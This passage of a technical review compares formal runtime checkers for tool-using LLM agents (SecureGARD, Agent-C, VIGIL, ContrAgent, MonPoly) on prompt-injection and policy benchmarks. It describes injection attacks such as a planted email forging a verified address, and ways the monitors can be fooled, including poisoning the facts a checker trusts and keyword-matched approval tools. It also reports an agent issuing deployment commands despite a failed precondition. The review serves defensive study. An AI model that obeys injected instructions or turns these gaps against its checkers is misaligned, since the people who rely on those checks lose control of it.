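Here a is the action class, for instance SendEmailAction, and E lists the action's effects. R gives each argument a role, such as recipient. C describes the context, including whether the call belongs to the current plan, where its arguments came from and what the system has verified so far. All later steps use x. Xiong and colleagues specify what grounding must produce, but not how to pick a class for an unfamiliar tool.

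The TBox connects action classes to state classes through four relations:

- requires(a, s): s must hold before a may run.
- establishes(a, s): a successful run of a makes s true.
- invalidates(a, s): a successful run of a makes s false or unusable.
- observes(a, s): the result of a can reveal whether s holds.

In the clinic, requires(Disclosure, ApprovedRecord) would make every fax and email wait for an approval. Adding invalidates(Disclosure, ApprovedRecord) would cancel the approval after each disclosure, so the next one would need a new approval. The relations can't express an approval that expires after 24 hours, and Xiong and colleagues list temporal and conditional dependencies among the gaps in their vocabulary.

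Before it looks at requirements, the checker compares the action with an "execution boundary". This is a set of limits on the agent's authority, which the system derives from the user's request, the capabilities of the tools and the origin of the arguments. One axiom, present from the start, forbids any state-changing action that serves neither the user's original goal nor an admitted revision of the plan. An action that crosses the boundary is *forbidden*. For any other action the checker runs the closed-world test by computing the missing states

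M = Req(x) \ State(A).

If M is empty, the action is *ready* and runs. Otherwise it is *waiting*, and the system records the missing state in TaskState, which lists the task's finished actions, pending actions and unmet requirements. The agent may propose a step that would supply the missing state.

After a successful run with result o, the ABox becomes

A′ = (A \ Inv(x)) ∪ Est(x) ∪ Obs(x, o).

The system deletes the states that the action invalidates and adds those that it establishes or reveals. It adds a revealed state to the ABox only if structured data in the result confirm it. It adds an established state because the tool ran successfully and, according to an axiom, success brings that state about, so a wrong axiom or a false report of success would create a false fact. It never adds free text or the agent's own claims to the ABox.

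### A forged verification

Xiong and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a constructed example. A user asks the agent to send the file `payroll.pdf` to Dora. In a planted email, an attacker gives an address for Dora and claims that it is already verified. The agent proposes to send the file there.

1. Grounding classifies the call as a SendEmailAction. The TBox contains requires(SendEmailAction, VerifiedRecipient), so the call needs a verified fact that links Dora to this address.
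2. The ABox contains no such fact, and the claim in the email cannot add one. The call is waiting, and TaskState keeps it together with the missing requirement.
3. An observes axiom identifies a contact lookup as a way to get the evidence. The agent proposes the lookup, which goes through the same check, comes out ready and runs.
4. The lookup returns Dora's real address, which differs from the one in the call. The checker judges the original call again and now returns forbidden.

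The checker does not have to recognise the email as an attack. At step 2, it would treat a legitimate but unconfirmed address the same way. A gate that could only allow or block would also have stopped the transfer there, but the agent would not have learned what was missing. If the agent now proposes the address from the lookup, the checker treats that as a new call and applies the same check.

### Adding axioms before the freeze

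Human experts can write the axioms, but Xiong and colleagues started from a small ontology and had GPT-4o propose additions from training runs. They split AgentDojo's user tasks into 40 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation and 50 per cent for testing, and kept all variants of a task in the same set.

The procedure first discards failures that are not evidence about the ontology, such as those caused by a bad plan, a broken tool or an unreliable observation. Each remaining run yields a record ⟨a, S⁻, S⁺, y, g⟩ with the action class, the verified states before and after, the outcome, and a label g for the user task. The label prevents repeats of one task from counting as independent evidence. GPT-4o receives summaries of these records without names, raw tool outputs, or validation or test data. It may propose only axioms that use the four relations and existing classes.

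To propose requires(SendEmailAction, VerifiedRecipient), for example, GPT-4o has to cite at least two tasks in which the action waited or failed without a verified recipient, and contrast them with tasks in which the same action was ready with one. An ordinary mail server delivers to unverified addresses, so the waiting must come from some rule already in the checker, not from the tool. Xiong and colleagues forbid using existing axioms as evidence for the same relation, but they don't explain where the waiting in their example comes from. Runs can show what an action needs in order to work, but it is less clear whether they can also show what it needs in order to be safe.

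A proposed change enters the ontology only if it passes four tests:

- The training evidence supports it, and it corrects the error that prompted it.
- HermiT, a reasoner for OWL 2, finds no contradiction in the changed ontology.
- A list of protected conclusions still follows. In the experiments this list had six entries, about which actions start out ready and how the initial prohibition behaves.
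- It does not conflict with the validation runs. These can veto a change but cannot count in its favour.

The procedure picks the passing change that adds and removes the fewest axioms. Xiong and colleagues accepted 24 new axioms this way and then froze the TBox.

The consistency test can miss a false axiom, because an axiom can be false without contradicting any other. For example, the invented axiom establishes(ReadEmail, VerifiedRecipient) might not contradict the rest of the ontology, yet it would let the agent verify a recipient by reading the attacker's message. Only the evidence requirements and the validation runs guard against such an axiom, and the validation set contains about ten tasks.

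The initial prohibition is also frozen, but TaskState and the ABox start afresh with each task. No language model helps choose between ready, waiting and forbidden.

### Attack success and usefulness

Two further benchmarks test the frozen ontology on tools not used to train it. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) covers ten scenarios. Xiong and colleagues used only its prompt injections, leaving out its poisoned memories, backdoors and mixed attacks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) pairs 60 tasks about shopping, software repositories and daily life with attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, or on the newer Qwen3.8-Flash. In the table, each pair of percentages gives the result without SecureGARD, then with it.

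| Model and benchmark | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 67.4 → 58.8 | 37.3 → 61.6 | 27.3 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ASB | 51.7 → 34.8 | 37.7 → 32.5 | 49.1 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 46.7 → 20.0 | 35.7 → 22.5 | 50.0 → 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDojo | 87.3 → 61.4 | 69.9 → 69.8 | 2.8 → 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, ASB | 23.7 → 35.3 | 14.8 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 0 |
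| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDyn | 73.3 → 26.7 | 69.6 → 21.2 | 2.2 → 0 |

SecureGARD offers a good trade-off for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, where the agent's score falls by about nine percentage points without an attack and rises by 24 under attack. The trade-off is very poor for Qwen3.8-Flash on AgentDyn. Without an attack, the undefended agent completes 44 of the 60 tasks and the defended agent completes 16. Across the 560 attack cases, SecureGARD prevents roughly a dozen successful attacks, but the agent completes roughly 270 fewer tasks. An operator would accept that only if they considered the average attack very harmful.

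The tasks explain part of the loss. Li, Wen and colleagues designed AgentDyn so that the agent discovers necessary steps only as it works, sometimes from helpful instructions on a web page or in an email. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need such replanning. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark study, classes just 18 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks as fully specified by the user's request. SecureGARD could block a legitimate step because the step lies outside the user's goal as the system understands it, or because the system has removed the instruction that called for the step. The published results don't separate these causes.

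Other defences do no better on AgentDyn. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, also allowed no attacks and completed no tasks. The closest competitor is DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which plans the expected calls in advance and asks a language model to judge departures from the plan that could cause harm. SecureGARD completed more tasks than DRIFT under attack in all six settings, and more without attack in five. On ASB with Qwen3.8-Flash, SecureGARD used about as many tokens and took about as long as the undefended agent.

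ASB's utility figures deserve little weight. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that the benchmark checks only whether the agent called a predefined set of tools, regardless of arguments or order, so an agent can get full marks by calling every tool it has.

The AgentDojo utility figure without attacks is not a result on unseen tasks, because its 97 runs cover all of the benchmark's user tasks and so must include the training tasks. The 477 attacked runs probably come from the test half. The larger version of AgentDojo that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used has 949 attack cases, and taking half the user tasks in each of its four environments, rounded up, gives 49 tasks and exactly 477 cases. If so, the zero in the last column is a result on unseen tasks.

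### One ontology on three sets of tools

The best evidence that the axioms themselves improve security comes from ASB. Xiong and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on it twice, once with the initial ontology and once with the 24 axioms learned from AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 4.3 per cent to zero, and all six protected conclusions still held. The share of tasks completed fell from 36.5 to 34.8 per cent without attacks and rose from 31.8 to 32.5 per cent under attack. If they used the same 400 attack cases as Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the added axioms stopped 17 attacks that had succeeded with the initial ontology.

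Those 17 attacks may have been less serious than they sound. ASB places the attacker's tools among those the agent is about to use and counts any call to one as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended GPT-4o agent choose its tools freely, the attack success rate dropped from 73.6 to 9.3 per cent. Even so, axioms learned from AgentDojo's tools changed the checker's decisions about ASB's tools in the intended direction, which a rule attached to the names of AgentDojo's tools could not have done.

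The evidence for transfer is weaker on AgentDyn because there is no comparison with the initial ontology. The benchmark has many new tools, but it shares email, banking, web pages, files and calendars with AgentDojo. It also follows AgentDojo's framework and by default uses the same generic attack. The zero result on AgentDyn could come from the execution boundary and the cleaning of tool results, both of which work without any of the 24 axioms.

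### Where the attacks stopped

SecureGARD edits tool results before the agent reads them. The program removes suspected injections while leaving the other fields of a result intact, and passes the same edited version to the agent, the grounding step and the ABox. Xiong and colleagues traced what happened in the 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini:

| Event | Runs |
|---|---|
| The system edited at least one tool result | 421 |
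| The agent proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal | 38 |
| The checker rejected or deferred such an action | 13 |
| Such an action ran | 26 |
| The attack succeeded | 0 |

The undefended agent carried out about 130 successful attacks on these cases, each of which needed at least one action that served the attacker. With SecureGARD, the agent proposed such an action in only 38 runs, so at least 90 or so of the 130 attacks failed without the checker needing to block anything. Most of that reduction presumably comes from editing tool results, though SecureGARD also changes the information the agent gets about its own progress, which may have helped.

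In the 38 runs that remained, the checker did worse than the headline result suggests. It blocked every attack-aligned action in 12 runs and let at least one through in the other 26. (The reported counts are 13 and 26, which add up to 39, so one run must have been counted in both groups.) None of the 26 runs completed the attacker's goal. A likely reason is that many goals need several steps. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the attacker's tasks in AgentDojo take between one and twenty. Still, once the checker lets part of an attack through, preventing the attacker's goal depends on the remaining steps failing.

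Xiong and colleagues ran ablations that removed one component at a time, and the results support a similar reading. Removing the initial prohibition, which ties state-changing actions to the user's goal, raised attack success to 1.7 per cent (8 of 477 runs). Removing the check of required states against the ABox raised it to 0.21 per cent, a single run that could easily be chance. The prohibition is formally an axiom, but its ablation also removed ordinary runtime code that enforced the same rule. The 8 attacks therefore show that the rule is useful, but not whether it has to be in an ontology.

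The ontology's effect on usefulness was much larger:

- Without the shared action classes, the agent completed 34.1 percentage points fewer tasks when nobody attacked and 29.3 points fewer under attack.
- Without the check of required states, it completed 10.7 points fewer under attack.
- Without the chance to recover from a waiting decision, it lost 8.3 points without attacks and 9.8 under attack, while attack success stayed at zero.

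Some of the first loss may arise because the remaining components no longer receive the input they were built for. Taken at face value, though, these numbers suggest that on AgentDojo the ontology mainly helps a restricted agent finish its work, and that other components are mainly responsible for stopping attacks.

None of the four ablations removes the editing of tool results, so they don't show how much that editing contributes. Results from other systems suggest that it could account for much of the protection. DRIFT uses a language model to find and mask instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request. With this component alone, Li, Liu and colleagues cut attack success against GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo from 30.7 to 9.0 per cent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a language model rewrite each tool result without suspicious content. They recorded no successful attacks in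 AgentDojo's 949 cases, against 57.7 per cent for the undefended GPT-4o agent. Their system has no ontology, no axioms and no record of verified facts, so a zero on AgentDojo is not evidence for an ontology in particular. On ASB the same rewriting left 16.3 per cent of attacks successful, partly because of the benchmark's odd definition of success, so the extra axioms may have contributed more there.

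### What zero in 477 rules out

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in 477 attempts is (1 − p)⁴⁷⁷. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/477) ≈ 0.0063.

Although no attacks succeeded, the true success rate could therefore be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or one attack in 160, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Xiong and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds, and no attack succeeded in 1,908 runs. Because these are the same 477 cases run four times, they do not justify lowering the bound to the 0.16 per cent that 1,908 independent runs would give. According to the documentation of *evalci* (2026), a statistics library, counting repeated samples of one question as independent observations understates the error. The repeats do show that the result was not due to a lucky random seed.

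Even the 477 cases aren't fully independent, since AgentDojo creates them by pairing each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that in the extreme case, where all outcomes in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation. If each of the 49 user tasks were such a group, the bound would rise from 0.6 to about 6 per cent. The appropriate figure lies between these two, but it can't be determined more precisely from the published data.

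These bounds all concern attacks drawn from the benchmark. AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed message that tells the agent to carry out the malicious task before the user's. Li, Wen and colleagues point out that many newer models have probably seen such templates in training. The undefended Qwen3.8-Flash agent resisted 97 per cent of the attacks on AgentDojo. When they released the benchmark, Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against one designed to evade that defence. Li, Liu and colleagues tried injections written to fool DRIFT's masking component, and attack success rose only from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that many more attacks got past their own rewriting step once the attacker knew how it worked.

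Xiong and colleagues report no test of this kind. An attacker who knew SecureGARD would gain little by telling the agent that an address is verified, because such claims don't enter the ABox. A better target would be the source of the ABox's facts. In Dora's case the decision depends entirely on the contact lookup, so anyone who could change her address book entry could have the payroll file sent to the wrong address with the checker's approval.

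## Controlled experiments with fixed rule languages

SecureGARD's axioms let one rule cover tools with different names. Most agent checkers have no such axioms. Their designers fix the event format and the rule language, and each operator needs rules for a particular application. Experiments with five such checkers show how well this approach works and how much the results depend on the language models that extract facts or draft rules.

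### Rules without classes

Without class axioms, the clinic's engineer has to name `fax_record` and `email_record` in every rule about disclosures, and edit each of those rules when the clinic adds another tool.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of this kind for its checker, Agent-C. A shop's policy requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity, either by email address or by name and postcode, before any task. The printed formula lets the agent call `get_order_details` only if `find_user_id_by_email` has already returned the owner of the order. On its own, the formula would block this call for a customer who gave a name and postcode, and it wouldn't cover other tasks, such as cancelling an order. An engineer can add clauses for these cases, but has to think of every combination of tools. With one class for identity checks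 and another for customer tasks, a single rule would cover every combination.

Some rule languages can express part of this inheritance. In *RVLLM*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025) write rules as implications that hold for every x, so one could be FaxRecord(x) ⇒ Disclosure(x). With that rule, their checker, RvLLM, could derive that a fax is a disclosure. The language has no "there exists", so it can't state that every disclosure goes to some recipient. It also has no operators for time, so it can't require the approval to come before the fax.

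*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks for contradictions between rules before deployment. The check treats "at most 5 calls so far" and "more than 7 calls so far" as unrelated symbols, so Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo add an axiom stating that the two cannot both be true. Their axioms relate quantities, not kinds of action.

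VIGIL uses a language model to compensate for the missing classes. For each run, the model receives the written policy and the tool names that occur in the run, and determines which tools the policy refers to.

### Facts extracted by a language model

RvLLM checks text answers instead of tool calls, but its experiments show how much a formal checker depends on grounding. An expert writes the rules and describes each predicate in plain English. A language model then reads the text, lists the people and things in it, and marks each predicate as true, false or unknown for each of them. An ordinary program then performs forward chaining, which means adding a rule's conclusion to the known facts whenever all the rule's conditions hold, and reports an error if two facts contradict each other.

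In one example, Alex chews gum on a train in Singapore, where the law forbids it, and the gum lands on a stranger. From the rule InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x), RvLLM infers that Alex is not chewing gum. This contradicts the story, so RvLLM reports a violation. It also infers that the stranger is not chewing gum, which the story doesn't mention. As with the clinic rule written into the TBox, the program treats a prohibition as a fact about what people do. This is harmless here because only contradictions count as violations, but the conclusion about the stranger would be worthless as evidence.

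Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 304 short stories, 280 of which contained a violation of Singapore's Rapid Transit Systems Act. A researcher spent three days turning 31 of the 53 regulations into rules. Each model judged the stories directly and also extracted facts for RvLLM to check against the rules. A violation counted as detected if either the model or RvLLM flagged it. Under this scoring, adding a second check cannot lower the detection rate or the number of false alarms.

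The results still suggest that the rules add information. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone missed 63 per cent of the violations. RvLLM caught about four fifths of these, while flagging 17 per cent of the harmless stories. A checker that flagged stories at random would have flagged equal shares of the missed violations and the harmless stories. With Qwen max, RvLLM caught about two thirds of the missed violations without any new false alarms. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because the published percentages fit a total of only 23 harmless stories, which makes 17 per cent four stories.

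The second task used follow-up questions. Suppose a model outputs that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. Under one rule, multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves the order, so RvLLM derives that 151.2 is greater than 152 and prompts the model to check this. If the model answers that it is false, its two answers contradict each other. Each model answered 100 such comparisons. The published counts for twelve models add up to 118 of 122 wrong answers caught and 14 false alarms. With the thirteenth model, the small Qwen 2.5 7B, extraction failed on every question.

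The third task gives the clearest measure of extraction errors. Twelve models solved 40 inequalities from school examinations and produced 144 wrong solutions, of which 61 contained a mistake covered by the expert rules. RvLLM found 45 of the 61 when DeepSeek-V3 extracted the facts, but only 23 when Qwen 2.5 32B did. The solutions, rules and forward chaining were the same both times, so the change of extraction model roughly halved the number of detected mistakes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method needs a powerful model for this step.

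Replacing the language model with an ordinary parser removes the randomness but not the errors. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) against the options listed in each tool's documentation. The program caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands but rejected 10 per cent of valid ones. All 198 false alarms involved real options that the parser had missed in the documentation. The parser makes the same mistake every time it reads the same text, so an engineer can reproduce and fix it.

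VIGIL also uses ordinary code to extract events. When Li and colleagues removed the arguments of commands and scripts from these events, the share of violating runs that VIGIL detected fell from 95.8 to 63.9 per cent, and its benign firing rate rose from 10 to 16 per cent.

### Deciding on a pending call

VIGIL represents each tool call as an event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or failure) and a short extract of the output. Its rule language has six basic forms. One of them, prec(ψ, ψ′), allows an event that matches ψ only after an event that matches ψ′. The clinic's rule becomes two statements, in which x links the two events:

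- prec(a fax or email with recipient = x, a successful directory lookup with contact = x)
- prec(a fax or email with record = x, a granted approval with record = x)

Take the violating trace from the clinic. Event e₁ is the directory lookup for Osei, e₂ is the approval of r17, and the pending event e₃ is the email with r71. For e₃, the second statement requires:

(e₃ is a fax or email) → (e₁ is a granted approval for r71) ∨ (e₂ is a granted approval for r71)

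The condition on the left is true. The first alternative on the right is false because e₁ is a lookup, and the second is false because e₂ concerns r17. VIGIL passes the facts and the requirement to Z3, a solver that decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", along with a minimal set of conditions that contradict the facts. That set contains only the requirement on e₃, so VIGIL blocks the email. If the email contained r17, the second alternative would be true and Z3 would return "satisfiable". The statement about recipients needs its own query, which is satisfiable because the lookup for Osei succeeded.

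The facts already fix every value in these queries, so the solver has nothing to search for. A simple loop over the earlier events would give the same verdict.

A statement in VIGIL can link two events through only one value. One statement can require an approval for the record being emailed, and another can require an approval for the recipient. Suppose the physician approves r17 for Osei and r71 for a different doctor. If the agent then sends r71 to Osei, the approval of r71 satisfies the statement about the record and the approval of r17 satisfies the statement about the recipient, so the email passes.

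Agent-C appends the proposed call to the trace and uses the solver to check whether some continuation would satisfy all the rules. Suppose the clinic requires the agent to notify the patient after every disclosure, but also forbids it to message the patient whose record is r17. Once the agent has faxed r17, it can't satisfy both rules, so Agent-C would reject the fax. VIGIL would release the fax and report the missing notification when the run ended. ContrAgent, which checks each rule separately, would also release the fax, then remind the agent to notify the patient, block the message, and record a failure at the end.

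Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is writing it. If Agent-C has access to the model's token probabilities, it lets the model generate the tool name and then one argument at a time, checking that each argument has the right type. The Z3 solver then checks the complete call. If the solver doesn't return "satisfiable", Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool name, and the model tries again. Providers of commercial models usually don't reveal all the probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to request the whole call again. After a fixed number of failures, it issues a harmless error message in place of the call.

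ContrAgent keeps a formula for the part of each rule still to be satisfied, and updates it after every event. If a rule forbids emails until an approval has arrived, the formula stays the same until the approval and then reduces to "true". The computation needed for each update therefore doesn't grow with the length of the trace. The formulas have no variables, so to compare record numbers the program has to store the approved number separately.

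The "contracts" in Xiao and colleagues' title are rules split into an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about its behaviour. The clinic could assume that the directory service returns valid entries and require the agent to disclose records only to people listed there. If the directory fails, the log records the fault as the environment's rather than the agent's. The gate blocks the action whether the directory or the agent is at fault.

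### What the scores measure

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Without the checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4 per cent for policy conformance and GPT-5 scored 83.7 per cent. With it, both scored 100 per cent, as did the open-weight models.

The paper also proves that every call Agent-C releases keeps the trace compliant with the formulas supplied to it. A perfect score against those formulas is therefore expected, and mainly confirms that the software works. It isn't evidence that the formulas match the shop's written policy.

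One of the printed formulas does not fully match the policy. The policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the formula accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or who owns it. A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore satisfy the formula but violate the policy, though another rule or the refund tool itself might prevent it.

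A second measure depends less on the formulas. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain and listed the calls they counted as harmful. Agent-C allowed none of the harmful sequences, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a checker caused harm in over 20 per cent of the retail cases. By the calculation used for SecureGARD, no harm in 17 independent tasks is still compatible with a true harm rate of up to 16 per cent.

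The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent stays within the policy, so a checker can raise this score by steering an agent that would have broken a rule to a permitted route.

ContrAgent's main live test used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, with 40 tasks in each. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that were stopped.

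| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The gap widened as procedures grew more complicated. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with the rules in its prompt completed only 18 per cent of the permitted tasks, while ContrAgent kept success at 77 per cent or above. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety under prompting fell to 45 per cent, but ContrAgent's remained at 98 per cent. These are strong results for enforcement, but they don't test translating ambiguous prose into contracts, because Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from constraints that SOPBench already supplies in structured form.

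ContrAgent's results on prompt injection deserve less weight. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, and the contracts cut attack success from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent while losing only one harmless task. However, the contracts identified legitimate recipients using the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real operator wouldn't have. Another version cut attack success to 0.79 per cent, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that its rules came from the attacks they tested it on. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

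In VIGIL's main test, 72 of the 152 recorded runs broke a written policy. VIGIL flagged 69 of these and 8 of the 80 harmless runs. Claude Opus 4.6, judging the whole trace, flagged 48 violations and 5 harmless runs. The selection of runs favours VIGIL, because Li and colleagues kept a violation only if they could identify it from the trace. Violations also made up almost half the runs, which raises VIGIL's precision. If only one run in a hundred broke a policy, about one alarm in eleven would be genuine at the same error rates.

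In AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, each rule specifies a triggering event, conditions and a response such as blocking. Li and colleagues found that it flagged 34 of the 72 violating runs and 12 of the harmless ones. In Kamath and colleagues' tests with open-weight models, it raised average conformance from 37.8 to 82.3 per cent. Both results come from developers of competing systems. Li and colleagues also gave AgentSpec no memory of earlier events, reasoning that its interface handles one pending action at a time. On SafeAgentBench, where a single action usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec and VIGIL had similar F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 96.0 and 96.3. VIGIL's large lead on the main test is therefore probably due to its access to earlier events.

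The table brings together the main measurements. The figures come from different tasks, so they don't rank the systems.

| System | Fixed before use | Who does the grounding | When the check happens | Safety | Usefulness | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RvLLM (transit law) | Predicates and expert rules | Language model | After the text is complete | 30–94% of violations found, against 12–78% by the models alone | 83–100% of harmless stories cleared | 1.6–15.8 s per story |
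| Agent-C | Rule language and rules | Program, which also reads the tools' data | While the model writes the call | 100% conformance, against 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 75.2% of tasks, against 71.8% | A new attempt after each rejection |
| VIGIL | Event format and rule language | Program; a language model writes rules for each run | Before a call by design; tested on recordings | 95.8% of violating runs found | 10% of harmless runs flagged | 4.38 s per run |
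| AgentSpec (rivals' tests) | Rules with triggers, conditions and responses | Program | When the agent proposes the triggering action | 47% of violating runs found; 82.3% conformance in the other test | 15% of harmless runs flagged | – |
| ContrAgent (SOPBench) | Predicates and contracts | Program | Before the call | 98%, against 32% without rules | 90% of permitted tasks, against 91% | 0.135 s per task |

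### Rules written by a language model

A deterministic check may still enforce the wrong rule if a language model wrote the rules. In one of VIGIL's false alarms, the written policy restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar. Claude Opus 4.6, which drafts VIGIL's rules, left "bulk" out of the rule, so the checker flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

Li and colleagues address the concern about determinism by using the model only to draft rules, never to judge a trace. The model may use only the tools, arguments and values that occur in the run, and a separate program rejects malformed drafts and reports clauses it cannot translate. These safeguards catch invented tool names, but the calendar rule passed them because it was well formed and used permitted terms. In the clinic, a rule that listed `fax_record` but omitted `email_record` would pass for the same reason.

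VIGIL drafts its rules from the vocabulary of each run, so the same policy could produce different rules in different runs, and identical calls could then receive different verdicts. Drafting takes 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds VIGIL needs per run, and the solver takes 0.27. Li and colleagues suggest storing the compiled rules and reusing them. This would save time and make the verdicts reproducible, but a stored list of tools would miss any tool added later, a problem that class inheritance solves.

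VIGIL found real faults even with imperfect drafting. Li and colleagues ran it on 216 executions of published "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools for agents, with harmless stand-ins for the external programs. It raised 44 alarms, and they confirmed 34 of them. In one case, the instructions in a skill from the software company Databricks required the agent to stop if the company's command-line program was missing or outdated. The version check did not return the required result, but the agent still issued deployment commands. Other skills in the package called for those commands without repeating the condition.

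Xiao and colleagues use the language model earlier, before deployment, to fill in templates from a fixed set of predicates. The system translates each formula back into English for a person to review. The finished contracts stay the same from run to run. Over three trials on SOPBench, ContrAgent's results in each domain varied by at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 points for the methods that relied on a model's judgement. A drafting error would also persist from run to run, so the reviewer has to notice when a word such as "bulk" is missing.

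This makes one of Xiao and colleagues' results hard to interpret. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the domain. When they also required it to satisfy every contract in all four attempts, the figure fell to zero in each of the three domains. They conclude that outcome tests miss procedural violations. That is plausible, but a few contracts stricter than the written policy could also lower the score.

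## Replaying recorded agent runs through a formal monitor

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Kekatos and colleagues, uses no language model in its checker, whereas VIGIL and ContrAgent use one to draft rules and RvLLM uses one to extract facts. Kekatos and colleagues took published recordings of agents under attack, used a list of keywords to turn the tool calls into typed events, and fed the events to an existing formal monitor. No agent ran during the study, so they tested every rule on the same behaviour. The monitor flagged about 70 per cent of the successful attacks, but also almost 30 per cent of the harmless runs.

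### Five rules and a list of keywords

The study's five generic obligations each require an approval before one type of risky action. For destructive actions the rule is

□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ◆approved(a) )

The other four rules have the same form. A tool belongs to a type if its name contains one of that type's keywords:

| Obligation | Type of action | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | Destructive action | delete, remove, cancel, wipe |
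| O2 | Removal of a protection | disable, unlock, bypass |
| O3 | Financial commitment | send_money, transfer, buy |
| O4 | Export of data | send_email, share, upload |
| O5 | Change to a device or configuration | set_, execute, reboot |

Another list, with words such as "confirm", "approve" and "verify", identifies approvals. Tools whose names begin with "get_", "read_", "search_" or a similar prefix produce no event, because they only look up information.

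Whether the monitor can detect a violation depends on the tools' names. In the clinic's case, neither `fax_record` nor `email_record` contains a keyword, since the list has "send_email" but not "email" alone. `ask_approval` doesn't count as an approval because the list has "approve" and "request_approval". The monitor would therefore receive no events from the clinic's agent and would never report a violation.

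The monitor in the study is MonPoly, which reads rules in metric first-order temporal logic, the language with variables and time windows that the clinic's rule also uses. MonPoly searches for violations, so it receives each rule in negated form:

destructive(c) ∧ ¬◆approved(c)

Here c is the number of the recording, so one approval covers every later action in it.

### From four tool calls to a verdict

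Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, published 483 attacks, each a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last call reveals the harm. Chain 395 passes through the monitor like this:

| Tool call | Matching keyword | Event in MonPoly's log | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_db` | none | none | – |
| `read` | none | none | – |
| `confirm_for_deletion` | "confirm" | @309 approval(395) | no |
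| `delete` | "delete" | @310 destructive(395) | no |

Positions 309 and 310 are in a single log that holds all the chains. At position 310, destructive(395) is true. The approval at position 309 makes ◆approved(395) true as well, so ¬◆approved(395) is false and MonPoly reports no violation. The only event in chain 0 is export(0). No approval precedes it, so MonPoly reports a violation.

The monitor followed its rule correctly when it did not flag chain 395, but it missed an attack, because STAC contains only attacks. The log shows that the agent called a tool with "confirm" in its name, but not that any person agreed to the deletion.

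MonPoly flagged the last step of 347 of the 483 chains (71.8 per cent). Kekatos and colleagues repeated the check with three other monitors, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness and another that uses a different decision procedure, and each also flagged 347 chains. This is good evidence that the software evaluates the formula correctly, but it can't reveal grounding errors, because the grounding happened before any monitor received the events. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second, so speed was not an obstacle.

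Most of the 136 missed chains end in an action outside the five types, such as a change to a calendar. In roughly 29 per cent of all STAC cases, the harm is in the content of a text, which these rules do not check. The monitor flags such a case only if the agent delivers the text with a tool on the list.

STAC has no harmless chains, so it can't be used to estimate how often a monitor raises false alarms. Its chains are also partly artificial, because language models planned the calls and tested them in simulated environments, and no agent freely chose the steps before the last one.

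### Alarms on attacks and on harmless runs

The main AgentDojo recordings are of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, running without any defence. They contain 6,680 attacked runs with readable tool calls, and the attack succeeded in 1,931 of these. AgentDojo also provides harmless runs. The last column of the table gives the benign firing rate, which is the share of harmless runs on which the monitor reports a violation.

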